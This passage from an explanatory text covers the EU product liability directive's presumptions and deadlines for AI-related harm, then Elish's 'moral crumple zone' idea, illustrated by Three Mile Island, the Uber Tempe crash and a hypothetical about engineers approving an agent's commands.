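| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
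| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, and not every gap in the record triggers one. A developer whose logs expired on schedule before anyone complained may have nothing left to disclose, so the claimant would probably have to rely on the last row and still show that a defect was likely. National courts will have to decide how to treat a company that let its logs expire after learning of the harm.

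A presumption determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Because it does not make a defect more probable, a safety investigator should not base a finding of cause on it.

The directive would not help the distributor, because only natural persons can claim under it. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. Someone injured by a care robot could claim. If the robot was defective and an attacker exploited the defect, the attacker's part would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The European Commission proposed similar help for negligence claims involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

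Member states must also change their own laws to match the directive by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing law to match it as far as they can. The older 1985 rules still govern products already on the market. They contain no comparable disclosure duty, and it is disputed whether they cover software. Developers update hosted models frequently, so courts may have to decide when an updated agent counts as a new product.

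### The moral crumple zone

Legal rules can still leave blame with the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones* describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had limited control over. The operator takes the blame and so protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

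One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, but not whether the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, and operators who misunderstood the plant's condition made the accident worse. An investigator who stopped at operator error would have left the misleading light in place.

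The Tempe crash partly fits Elish's description, because Uber's decisions had left the operator as the last safeguard. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The operator was also at fault for repeatedly looking away from the road. The risk that people lose concentration makes Uber's choices worse, but it doesn't excuse hers. The idea of a moral crumple zone is a reason to look beyond the nearest human when assigning blame, but it doesn't show that this person is innocent.

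To judge a supervisor fairly, an investigator needs to know what the person could see, how much time they had, whether they were authorized to stop the system, and whether anyone could have stayed alert under those conditions. Suppose the distributor responds to its loss by making an engineer approve every command, and the agent sends 300 an hour. The engineer has 12 seconds for each, and nearly all are harmless. If a bad command gets through, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the job. If the agent sends five an hour, each with a clear description of what it will delete, an engineer who approves them without reading has much less excuse.
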